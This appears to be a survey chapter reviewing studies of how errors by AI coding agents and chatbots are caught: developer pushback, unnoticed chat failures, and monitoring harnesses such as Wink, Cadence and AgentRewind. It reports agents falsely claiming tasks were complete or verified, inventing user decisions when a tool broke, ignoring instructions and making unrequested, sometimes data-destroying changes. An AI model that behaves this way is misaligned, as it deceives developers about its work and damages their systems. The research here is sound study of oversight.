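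This is likely because a bad command usually produces a clear error message at once. The file-permission errors that agents usually fixed in Snorkel's data did the same. But when only the developer sees the message, the developer has to pass it on. In one session, an agent used a symbol that the Windows command program PowerShell did not accept. The developer pasted in the error message, and the agent switched to separate commands. The study counts this as a fix after pushback, although the developer did little more than relay the error message.

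### What the errors cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Another 8.44% caused easily reversed damage, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, a developer wanted help with passwordless login for a web service. The agent's changes replaced the database of user accounts and destroyed existing data, and a later change would have deleted the accounts again.

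The distinction between lost effort and minor damage is rough. The severity labels matched the experts' labels in only 64% of test cases, the lowest rate for any part of the labeling. The effort category also groups one wasted message with an afternoon of rework, because the researchers did not measure developers' time.

Tang and colleagues argue that serious damage was rare partly because developers stepped in before errors could spread. This is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of unsupervised sessions. Terminal sessions, where people tend to delegate larger tasks, provide some indirect support. When agents damaged something in those sessions, the damage reached external systems 7.82% of the time, compared with 1.60% in editors. The agents and tasks also differed between the two settings, so closer supervision may not explain the lower rate in editors.

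### False reports of success

Agents misreported their own work in 22.58% of episodes. In one case, a developer asked an agent to verify every part of a task. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete, which made it seem unnecessary for the developer to check. When the developer then tried to add an internet address, the program failed because the database lacked a column it needed.

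The 22.58% applies only to episodes in which someone objected, so it does not mean that agents misreport more than a fifth of their work. It excludes false reports that developers believed and the many accurate reports that gave them nothing to object to.

Transluce, an AI research lab, searched for false reports by coding agents, whether or not users had objected to them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions from the lab's own work and from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. Claude Opus 5 compared what agents told users with the evidence in the logs, and GPT-5.6 Sol challenged each case that Opus had marked as severe. A false claim counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. The models found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions.

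One agent was supposed to interview a user about a product and write down the decisions. Its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a choice for each one and saved the choices in a file for other agents to follow. The user noticed only because they could not remember being asked anything. In a less serious case, an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it could not see without logging in.

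The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Tang and colleagues report a share of the problems that developers raised, including mild ones, while Transluce reports a share of sessions and counts only severe cases. Neither study reports how often an agent's claim to have finished is false, which is the most useful number for a developer.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 1,000 user messages fell by about eight each month. Misreporting and broken instructions made up a growing share of these episodes, while faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work made up a shrinking share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code more than it rewards following instructions or reporting honestly.

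The trend for misreporting is weaker than the trend for broken instructions. Broken instructions became a significantly larger share in both editors and terminals, but the rise in misreporting was not statistically significant in either setting alone. Some of that rise may therefore come from the growth of terminal sessions, where misreporting was already more common. Agents also did not necessarily make more false reports, since the total was falling while misreporting's share of it grew.

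### Pushback on half of all prompts

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection that Transluce searched. The sessions come from developers who installed Entire, a program that records coding sessions and links them to commits (saved changes in the code). The first release, in April 2026, supplied 5,785 of Tang and colleagues' sessions, so the two studies are not fully independent. By September, the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with more than 229,000 user prompts.

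In the September version, users interrupted Claude Code on 4.5% of prompts and pushed back after it had finished on another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%. The total rate stayed fairly stable over the months covered. It was similar whether the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code or none of it, so people who left the coding to the agent still checked at least some of the results.

The instructions for labelling pushback include changes of requirements, direction or scope, so this figure does not mean that every second reply contained an error. If a developer asks for tests and then writes "on second thought, skip the tests", that counts as a correction, although the agent did what it was told. "Change the button color to blue" does not count. People send both kinds of message as they work out what they want after seeing a first version, so much of the pushback may be ordinary refinement.

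Tang and colleagues' stricter count supports this. They found about one episode for every 20 user messages in terminal sessions, most of which were early SWE-chat data or similar work. Each of their episodes can include several objections to the same problem, and they looked only for problems that held the developer back. But if most pushback concerned real errors, these differences would have to be very large to explain the gap between one in 20 and nearly one in two.

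The labels also add some uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to label pushback because labeling each prompt required reading the whole preceding conversation, which made larger models expensive. The model agreed with human experts on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 cases, while two people working independently had agreed with each other in 94.4% of cases.

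Interruptions do not always indicate errors either. Claude Code can write a plan and then ask to leave planning mode before changing any files. That request made up only 0.1% of all tool calls but was the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. These users were stopping to revise a plan that the agent had not yet carried out.

Although users often pushed back, another model rated 87.5% of sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. The mean rating was 73.2, but the true average is probably lower because the collection includes only sessions after which the user committed something. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the mean would fall to 58.6 if abandoned failures missing from the collection made up 20% of all sessions.

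### Code that developers discard

Baumann and colleagues also traced each agent-written line to the next commit. Of this code, 59.4% survived, up from 44.3% in the April release. The two releases cover different developers and a different mix of agents, so the increase alone does not show that agents improved. Users deleted or chose not to commit most of the code that did not survive.

Discarded code is not necessarily wrong. A developer may ask for two designs and keep one, or delete a short script that the agent wrote to find the cause of a bug. The method can also miss code that the developer moved or rewrote, but this seems to be a minor issue, since 92 of 100 deletions checked did not reappear in the commit in any form.

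Surviving code is not necessarily correct, either. When agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of what the agents produced, compared with 55.9% when people and agents both contributed. Better code or less careful checking could explain the difference. The largely agent-written commits also introduced more possible security flaws, at 0.47 per 1,000 lines compared with 0.15 for shared work. An automatic scanner flagged these flaws by looking for risky patterns, so some may be harmless. Still, a mistake that nobody removes can count as useful output in the survival rate.

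### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that is unsure what a developer wants can prevent an error by asking before it starts. Asking could have prevented many of Tang and colleagues' episodes. They traced 44.1% of the cases where an agent misread the developer's wishes to a gap in the request. For example, the agent could have asked the person who wanted pagination what kind they had in mind.

In SWE-chat, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of 500,000 sessions from its own records, however, reports that Claude Code stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. The gap was widest on complex tasks, where Claude Code asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. Baumann and colleagues were surprised by how much lower their SWE-chat figure was.

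Part of the difference may come from what each study counts as a stop. Baumann and colleagues illustrate clarification with Claude Code's built-in question tool. Across all agents, their data contain 8,601 uses of that tool, or about one for every 27 prompts, which is close to their 3%. If they counted only these uses, they missed questions the agent asked in ordinary text. Anthropic's study counts a much broader range of stops, including those to offer a choice between approaches (35%), collect diagnostic information or test results (21%), and request passwords or other access (12%). Only 13% of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

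The two datasets also differ in users and dates. Anthropic's data come from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover Claude Code's whole user base, while SWE-chat covers developers who agreed to publish their sessions between January and September 2026. Claude classified the stops in Anthropic's study, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, although it acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

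Anthropic compares how often the agent asks questions only with how often users interrupt it while it is working. In SWE-chat, users pushed back after the agent had finished about ten times as often as they interrupted it. An agent could therefore ask questions more often than users interrupt and still leave most of the correcting to them.

In Anthropic's data, users gave missing technical information or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users had received enough help (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%). New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approval. As Anthropic suggests, they seem to have moved from checking each action in advance to watching for trouble, but they may also interrupt more because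 they give the agent harder tasks.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which makes it less likely that interventions fell because people were paying less attention.

### When developers say they intervene

It is often unclear from logs why developers typed what they did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about their work with coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Fewer reported intervening because the agent was about to run a risky command (34%).

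This matches the logs, where agents broke instructions or misread requests far more often than they caused serious damage. The percentages count each developer once, no matter how often they intervened, so they do not show that misunderstandings are twice as frequent as risky commands.

Developers also wanted agents to pause at some of the points where they had seen agents fail. 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had intervened because an agent did too much, 59% wanted a pause whenever the agent departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

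Developers miss some errors even when they have a chance to stop them. In the survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. This was almost as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%). Reviewing the code can miss an action such as reading a password file, which leaves no trace in the finished program. Half of the developers also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

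Of the respondents, 41% also said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits from memory, and the researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions, many because people had answered too quickly. The survey is better evidence of what developers look out for than of how often agents make mistakes.

### Replaying sessions with simulated users

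Logs are a poor way to compare agents because each agent faces different developers and tasks. Researchers have therefore used logs to build tests in which every agent gets the same request and a language model plays the developer. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns 109 sessions, chosen from 11,260, into repeatable tasks and counts how often the simulated user has to correct the agent. Stronger agents generally completed more tasks and needed fewer corrections. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gives the agent an incomplete request. Its simulated user reveals further requirements in feedback, much as in Laban's experiments, but can also look through the agent's files.

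The simulated user has to react to things that never happened in the original session. If a developer complained that one agent had committed its changes too early, it would make no sense to repeat the complaint to an agent that waited. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) therefore works out what the developer wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request. The simulated user then complains only if the new agent gives it a reason.

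Their score takes account of both the result and the number of messages the user had to send:

burden-adjusted success = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

Neither count includes the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals but needs seven further messages where the real developer sent five, its score is 80 × 6/8 = 60. An agent that reaches the same result with three further messages scores 120.

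Kim and colleagues tested five models on 58 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met almost the same share of goals (65.3% and 65.1%), but Opus scored higher (81.6 to 78.0) because it needed slightly fewer messages. The ranking depended on how the developer worked, so a single score for correction burden can miss differences that matter to a particular developer. GPT-6 Sol came first on tasks where no request depended on events during the session, but fourth on tasks where a failed test or a review could lead to a new request.

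Both Claude scores are well above the share of goals met, which means the simulated users sent fewer messages, on balance, than the real developers had. The newer agents may have needed less correction, and the simulated users may have been easier to please, but we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

Kim and colleagues tested whether simulated users respond to an agent's mistakes by running two versions of the same agent. They told one to repeat the actions that the real developer had objected to and the other to avoid them. If the simulated user responds to mistakes, the version that avoids them should win more than half of the comparisons. It won 66.3% with SWE-WhatIf's simulated user, 55.6% with SWE-Together's and 50.6% with SWE-INTERACT's. The last two results are statistically indistinguishable from chance.

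SWE-Together's simulated user follows a list of the original developer's messages. At least once in 96.1% of replays, the agent did something new and the simulated user, with nothing suitable to send, let it continue. An agent that departs from the original session could therefore appear to need little correction. In 52.2% of replays, SWE-WhatIf's simulated user made a different mistake by asking for work that the real developer had never requested. Another group should repeat the comparison because Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the winning system, and had to adapt SWE-INTERACT's simulated user to their tasks.

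They also asked 16 developers to judge simulated versions of themselves. The developers marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Three complained that their simulated versions kept insisting on a point they would have let go.

In SWE-WhatIf, the simulated user treats a result as satisfactory if the original developer did not object to it. If the developer missed an error or fixed it without comment, the simulated user can therefore accept that error from every later agent.

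## Ordinary chats and failures nobody mentions

Most chats involve no program to run and no test to fail, so a user's silence is weak evidence that the answer was right. Two large studies of chat logs report figures that seem to conflict. One counted what users do when a conversation runs into trouble and found that they responded actively in 78.7% of such conversations. The other counted failures that users never mentioned and found that they made no complaint about 78% of failures.

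### Friction in 250,000 conversations

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from two weeks in April and May 2026. All came from Anthropic's ordinary chat service, not its coding agent. The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran their questions through Clio, a tool in which a language model reads each conversation, answers set questions about it and groups similar answers. Outsiders receive only descriptions of the groups and their sizes.

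The model first checked each conversation for friction, breakdown, difficulty or misalignment, including misunderstandings, wrong outputs, unmet expectations and rounds of clarification. It found at least one of these in 49.7% of conversations, and for those it described what went wrong, where the trouble came from and what the user did next. It also judged whether the friction was productive, meaning that it led to progress such as a clearer request or a better output.

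Friction is therefore a much broader category than error. The researchers give an example from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from users who got free access in exchange for their data. A user asked for a comic video script about "the NK", and ChatGPT wrote about North Korea. The user explained that NK meant the Night King, the villain in *Game of Thrones*, and got a new script. The request was ambiguous, and the model guessed instead of asking. In the Claude conversations, the labelling model attributed 42.0% of friction to both the user and the AI, 38.6% to the AI alone and 19.4% to the user alone.

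### What users did next

Users corrected the output or supplied missing material or evidence in 49.7% of the conversations with friction (coincidentally the same figure as before). They reworded the request in 22.3% and restarted in 0.8%. In the rest, they asked clarifying questions, went along with the reply, changed the subject or gave up. The label "active" is generous because it includes pressing the model to get past a refusal.

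The figure for restarts is probably too low, because Shao and colleagues could count only restarts within the same chat. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) followed WildChat users from one session to the next and found that users began 10.7% of sessions by correcting or rewording a request from the previous 30 minutes. Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new chat when a conversation has gone wrong, but a user who does so seems to have abandoned the first chat.

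Corrections and added evidence led to a productive outcome in 61.8% of cases, and clarifying questions in 67.1%. Some specific responses did better, including challenging the model's reasoning (81.5%), asking for a simpler output (80.3%) and correcting a factual error (76.8%). Rewording tended to do worse. Simple rewording was unproductive in 19.8% of cases, and rewording after an image was removed in 40.4%.

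These rates don't show which response works best. Someone who corrects a factual error already knows the right answer, while someone who rewords a request may not know what went wrong. The definition also raises the rate for clarifying questions, because clarification itself counts as a productive outcome. And a conversation can make progress but still end with a wrong answer.

### Who starts the repair

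Shao and colleagues recorded how users responded but not how often Claude noticed a problem first, so their data can't show who started each repair. Shaikh and colleagues provide better evidence. They used GPT-4o-mini to label messages in WildChat, Microsoft's Bing Chat logs, and MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person plays the assistant.

In the chats with AI, 18% of users' messages directly corrected a misunderstanding and 5% reworded an earlier request. In MultiWOZ, the figures were 3% and 4%. The AI assistants asked for clarification in only 2% of their messages, a third as often as their users did. Instead, they gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their messages.

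Like AI, the people playing the assistant in MultiWOZ seldom asked for clarification (in only 2% of their messages), yet their users rarely had to correct them. This suggests that a lack of questions may not fully explain why users correct AI so often. But the tasks differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much asking more questions would help.

One correction was often not enough. About 12% of WildChat users' messages were attempts to fix a breakdown, but the share rose to 30% when the user's previous message was also an attempt. In *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work*, Vishwarupe, Jirotka and Shadbolt (2026) call it "asymmetric repair" when users are left to fix breakdowns. They interviewed 16 designers, developers and other practitioners, and describe users who have to diagnose misunderstandings and work out which assumptions the model is missing.

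### Finding a failure without a complaint

A failure can be visible in the transcript even if the user never objects. The reply may contain a false statement, contradict itself, ignore a word limit or answer a different question. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for such signs in English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, most of them with GPT-4. Sonnet 4.5 was much more capable than GPT-4, so it could recognise mistakes that the chatbot and the user had missed.

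Sonnet could attach any of 28 labels to a conversation, including "goal failure", which meant that the reply had not done what the user explicitly asked. In the March 2026 version of the study, Sonnet gave this label to 29,640 of 168,563 conversations (18%). Potts and Sudhof set aside the 6,582 of these that also had a label for an overt sign of trouble, such as a correction from the user. They call the remaining 23,058 (78% of the goal failures) invisible failures.

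That share depends heavily on short chats. In 63.5% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message, so the log couldn't show a later objection. If every failure in a one-message chat was counted as invisible, about half of all the failures came from such chats. Among failures in longer conversations, 54.7% were invisible, which is a better guide to how often people who kept talking didn't mention a failure.

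The way the conversations were selected largely explains the conflict with Shao's figure. Friction is often recognisable because the user corrects the AI, so a sample of conversations with friction will contain many users who responded. Potts and Sudhof started from the quality of the AI's reply, and included people who left after reading it.

They sorted the invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several. The Baltimore and Chicago examples in the table come from a real conversation, and the others are hypothetical.

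| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | The reply addresses a related but different request | A user asks about one clause in a lease and gets an overview of the whole lease |
| Confidence trap | The model states something false or unverified as certain | ChatGPT names Baltimore as the US city with the most gun murders in 2019 |
| Mystery failure | The labelling model finds a failure but gives no more specific label | A poem somehow misses the request |
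| Silent mismatch | The model misunderstands, gets a fact wrong or quietly substitutes something else | A user asks for a sad ending and gets a hopeful one |
| Contradiction unravel | The model's statements conflict | ChatGPT later lists 348 homicides for Baltimore and 492 for Chicago |
| Death spiral | Requests or replies recur with little change | The model offers nearly the same slogan three times |
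| Walkaway | The chat ends before the user has what they need | A reply breaks off and the user sends nothing more |
| Partial recovery | Something improves, but the goal still fails | The model fixes one of two faults in a formula |

Drift was the most common type, followed by the confidence trap, and each outnumbered all visible failures combined. Visible failures were unusually common in software development, where users can often see that code doesn't work and tend to say so. This fits the frequent pushback in coding sessions.

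The Baltimore conversation shows that it can be unclear what counts as a "failure". The user never objected, but asked how many homicides Chicago had and then which city had the most, and ChatGPT answered Chicago. The user had in effect started a repair with two ordinary questions and got a correct answer about homicides, yet the conversation still counts as an invisible failure.

### Would better models remove these failures?

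Potts and Sudhof think most of these failures come from how models behave in conversation, so greater ability alone would not remove them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 review 1,038 of the failures, including some visible ones. Opus classified 91% as involving the way the model and user interacted, and only 7% as mainly due to a lack of ability. In 79%, the model had answered instead of raising an ambiguity or asking for missing details. Opus predicted that 94% would persist with a much more capable model, although nearly all of these predictions were "probably" rather than "definitely".

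The 94% is probably too high, because a habit can persist without causing the same failures. Opus labelled 81% of the confidence traps as involving a real gap in ability, but still labelled 97% of them as likely to persist. A more capable model could give Chicago's figures just as confidently and get them right. A model that guesses what a vague request means will also fail less often if its guesses improve. In one of the study's examples, a teacher asked for 75 words of directions for a staff meeting and got a generic text that was too long. A better model could keep to the limit without asking any questions, though it might still have to guess the intended subject and age group.

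Developers can also train models to ask more questions or admit uncertainty, so the habits may change. Researchers could test this directly by applying the same labels to conversations with newer models, instead of asking a model to predict what those models would do.

### What complaints and ratings leave out

A service that counts only complaints or pushback can't tell whether errors fell or users reported a smaller share of them. Suppose one chatbot fails 100 times and its users object to half of the failures, while another fails 200 times and its users object to a fifth. The first gets 50 complaints and the second gets 40, so the chatbot with more failures looks better. Users in different fields also differ in how well they can spot mistakes, so it is risky to compare complaints across fields such as code and health advice.

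Satisfaction ratings don't solve this, because a user who believes a wrong answer may be pleased with it. Ratings also depend on what people expected. In an experiment in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), some participants were told they were using a leading model and others an older, weaker one. The first group still had a higher opinion of the model after using it. Whether the model had met participants' expectations predicted how their opinions changed, but how well they did on the task did not.

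The end of a chat is just as hard to interpret. Suppose someone asks for a cover letter, gets a draft with the wrong job title and closes the window. They may take a few seconds to correct the title in a word processor, send the letter without noticing the mistake, or give up and write their own. The chat log is identical in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from it whether anyone corrected the error. The log would also have ended the same way if the draft had been right.

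The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 Claude conversations from January 2026. When Claude produced something such as code or a document, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context than in other conversations, and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. They may have checked less because the work looked finished. They may also have checked it outside the conversation, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague, which Anthropic acknowledges it could not observe. Measuring unreported failures properly would require testing the outputs and asking users what happened next.

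### How far to trust the labels

Both studies use language models to label far more conversations than people could read. The labels are good enough to show that users let many failures pass without complaint, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

Shao and colleagues tested each of their questions on ten WildChat conversations. At first, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human labels only 56% of the time. The researchers then revised the instructions until it matched them all, so the perfect match shows that the instructions fit those ten conversations. A perfect score on ten new conversations would still be consistent with a true accuracy of about 75%. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking any labels on the Claude conversations.

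Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations and judged the labels to be good, but they had Sonnet's analysis in front of them, which may have influenced them. Opus considered 95% of the failures it reviewed to be real or plausible, but it reviewed only conversations that Sonnet had marked as failures, so the figure doesn't measure how many Sonnet missed. When Opus and GPT-5.2 labelled 2,000 conversations from scratch, Opus produced a mix of types similar to Sonnet's, though not necessarily in the same conversations. GPT-5.2 assigned fewer labels and found many more mystery failures.

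The labels can also contradict each other. More mystery failures were rated "acceptable" overall than "poor", although "acceptable" means the chatbot accomplished the task with manageable problems. Some of the failures rated "acceptable" may be minor faults, or not failures at all.

A user's reaction is harder to judge from text than a word limit or a homicide figure, which a reader can check. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked unsatisfactory replies. Models had to identify the user messages that followed those replies. One such message was just "SHORTER". GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when given only the user's message and 19.9% when also given the chatbot's reply, compared with 17.8% for chance. The best method reached about 33%. The models were given at most one earlier message, so they might do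 better with whole conversations.

More context doesn't always help, though. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models had access to the same papers and other material as the users of a research tool. When the models predicted which personalised parts of the tool's reports people would dislike, they did no better than if they had always given the most common answer.

People also find it hard to judge someone else's satisfaction. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human raters picked which of two conversations they thought the user would find more satisfying, or called it a tie. They agreed with each other 47.4% of the time and with two language models 59.0% of the time. A model can therefore match outside observers fairly well even if neither's ratings reflect what the user thought.

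## Monitoring software and other agents as correctors

Separate software may catch an error that neither the model nor the user notices. A harness can run a second model that reads the agent's work in progress and sends the agent corrections. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind at Meta, where thousands of developers use coding agents.

### What Wink looks for

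The researchers chose what to look for by reading hundreds of runs that developers had marked "Dislike". In specification drift, the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested. Reasoning problems are mainly loops, such as repeatedly reading the same unchanged file. In tool call failures, the agent keeps using a tool incorrectly, for example by leaving out a required setting.

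The researchers then had a language model search about 42,900 runs from five weeks of ordinary use. It found at least one of these problems in 29% of them. Agents ignored instructions in 16%, misused tools in 14%, made unrequested changes in 7% and got stuck in loops in 5%. Claude Opus 4.5, a better model than Claude Sonnet 4.5, ignored instructions less often (13.2% of runs, compared with 18.7%) but looped more often (3.6%, compared with 2.2%).

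During a run, Wink checks the agent's history at fixed intervals (every five steps in one experiment). If it finds a problem, the harness adds a message to the history with instructions on what to do and what to avoid. In one run, a developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began reading the code instead of using the tool. Wink's message named the right tool and setting, and the agent then used them.

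The agent keeps working during each check, so it loses no time, but the message may arrive a few steps late. Developers never see these messages, so they aren't interrupted, but they also don't learn that the agent went off course. Bainbridge described a similar problem with automatic controllers, which could hide a fault by compensating for it.

### How much the messages helped

A language model read each run up to 15 steps past the message and judged whether the agent had recovered. It counted a recovery if the problem did not recur and the agent made clear progress. The last column of the table combines the published counts.

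| Problem | Runs with one message | Runs with several messages | All runs with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems (loops) | 94.3% | 73.8% | 79.6% |
| Tool call failures | 91.6% | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Specification drift | 87.8% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% | 84.9% |

Nanda and colleagues' headline figure is the 90.9% for runs with one message. But if a message fails, Wink will probably find the problem again and send another, so the run no longer counts as a one-message run. The combined 84.9% avoids this bias. It may still be too high, because when people checked a small sample, only 86% of the recoveries the model reported were real.

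Recovery is also defined more loosely here than in ReInBench, where the error or its obstacle had to be gone. An agent that stopped making unrequested changes could count as recovered even if those changes were still in the code. Some agents would have recovered anyway, as Nanda and colleagues saw when a message was delayed.

Comparisons with unassisted agents show a much smaller benefit. In one experiment, Wink checked two groups of runs but sent messages in only one. It found problems in 15.1% of checks in the group with messages and 18.6% in the group without, a reduction of just under a fifth.

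In the other experiment, Meta switched Wink on for half of its live traffic for 15 days. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and the agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often.

That average includes many sessions in which Wink had nothing to correct. If about 29% of sessions had a problem, and engineers intervened equally often whether or not there was one, the overall drop would mean a drop of about 14% in the affected sessions. The true figure is probably lower, since engineers are likely to intervene more when something is wrong. None of the live measures shows whether the finished code was correct.

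The effect may be small partly because the monitor works from the same conversation as the agent, so it can't tell the agent what the developer wanted but never said. Such unstated wishes were a common source of trouble in Tang's logs. For specification drift, Wink's message sometimes led the agent to stop and ask the developer, which may be the right response but adds to the developer's work.

### Loops and ignored advice

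Four researchers sorted a sample of runs by hand to find out why agents had recovered or failed to recover. The most common kind of recovery was getting out of a loop, at 39%. Another 26% of recoveries came after the agent received a reminder of the original task with an updated plan. In 17%, the agent received a message not to do too much, and in another 17%, it received the right settings for a tool.

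The 39% is a share of the successes, not a success rate. In the full data, loops had the lowest combined recovery rate of the three problems. They seem easy to interrupt once but hard to end permanently, since 71% of runs listed under loops received more than one message, compared with 37% of those listed under tool call failures.

When agents did not recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the message (37%). Others ended the task too early (22%), ran into a fault in the editor or a tool (19%), faced a difficult conflict between two sets of code changes (11%) or misjudged their own state (11%). The model that made the mistake still decides how to respond to a written message, so even a correct message can have no effect.

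### Advice at the wrong moment

Monitors also face the wait-or-intervene problem that ReCoF addresses. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that gave advice every five steps. At step 10, the agent opened the exact code that contained the bug, but the monitor wrongly concluded that the agent had not found it and told the agent to keep looking. At step 15, the monitor suggested a fix, but by then the agent had decided to submit its work unfinished.

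Liu and colleagues argue that a model assigned to give corrective advice tends to find something to correct. Their alternative, LivePlan, uses fixed rules to detect trouble, such as repeated actions or an attempt to submit untested code, and calls a model for advice only when a rule applies. DeepSeek-V3 completed 21.8% of one set of difficult coding tasks on its own, 28.8% with regular advice similar to Wink's, and 34.1% with LivePlan. The advice came from a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, so part of each gain may come from that model's knowledge of programming rather than from better error detection.

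Fixed rules miss errors that look like normal work. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan on 300 tasks. The agent failed 152, and in 35 of those failures no rule ever applied. In these 35 runs, the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty fix or fixed only part of the problem. Each step looked reasonable to a reader who didn't understand the bug.

Wang and colleagues also tested how often a monitor should check. They split the tasks by whether the agent had solved them alone. With a check every three steps, the agent solved 37 of the 155 tasks it had previously failed, but only 22 with a check every 15 steps. On the 145 tasks it had previously solved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval. Some results would have changed on a second attempt without any monitor, so these numbers don't show exactly how many runs the monitor turned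 from failure to success or the reverse. The comparison between intervals is more reliable and suggests that frequent checks mainly help agents that are already struggling.

The monitoring software Cadence checks an agent less often while the agent is doing well and returns to frequent checks after a serious error. It can also discard a proposed action before the agent carries it out. With Cadence, one agent harness solved 76 more tasks out of 300, and another solved 47 more.

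### Specific instructions and a limit on retries

A harness may not need a second model for errors that produce a recognisable message. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose harness sorts failed tool calls into six types: missing permission, missing file, failed edit, syntax error, too many requests and timeout. The harness then gives the model an instruction written for that type. For example, if an edit fails because the file has changed, the instruction is to read the file again and retry with its current content.

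OpenDev stops after three such instructions for the same series of errors, and the agent then moves on or asks the user for help. Bui found that without a limit, some reminders appeared at every step and agents began looping on the reminders. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a similar precaution, with a minimum gap between corrections and a check against repeating them.

OpenDev also handles agents that ignore advice. Its harness records the last 20 tool calls. If the agent makes an identical call three times, the harness skips the call and adds a warning. If the agent then repeats the call, the harness pauses the agent and asks the user whether to continue, so the agent can't ignore the warning and keep going.

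However, the rule is crude: it would miss an agent that changes one irrelevant detail in each call, and an agent that sensibly reran the same tests after each of three edits would trigger it. Bui says that specific instructions worked substantially better than a general request to try again. His paper is an engineer's account of building the tool, so this is weaker evidence than Meta's live comparison. The method also depends on an error message, so it would not correct an order for nine trophies instead of ten.

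### Returning to an earlier state

Good advice can't help much if the agent has already destroyed something it needs. *SecondChance* gave agents plans for reversing such damage, but the agents often failed to carry them out. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a plan by saving the agent's history and working files before each step. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point and write a note about what went wrong. The harness then restores the history and files to that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

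In one task, an agent had to repair a library for reading astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, including six that were deliberately broken and had to stay that way. All three methods in the comparison had trouble with the broken files:

- An agent that could only keep going ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. It later made new broken files, but they did not match the originals, and it met nine of the ten requirements.
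- An agent that had to start again after each failure got the original files back but lost its finished repairs every time. After 26 restarts, it met eight requirements.
- The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake with the setting, then went back to just before it ran the program. It kept its repairs, recovered the original files and met all ten requirements.

Zhuang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. GPT-5.4 attempted 82 engineering tasks with each version of the method.

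| What the harness restores | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so the agent keeps going | 62.2% |
| History and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| History only, with a note | 43.9% |
| Files only, with a note | 65.9% |
| History and files, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring only the history was worse than never going back. The agent's record then ends before the mistake, but the files still contain the mistake's effects. In the astronomy task, the agent would expect to find six broken files that no longer exist. Restoring only the files leaves a history that describes work that has disappeared and still contains the reasoning that led to the mistake. Without a note, an agent may also make the same mistake again.

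AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace. It can't recall an email, reverse a payment or undo a change to another company's service. Restoring the history may make such errors more likely to recur. If the agent sent an email after the point it returns to, the restored history doesn't include it, so the agent could send it again unless its note mentions the email.

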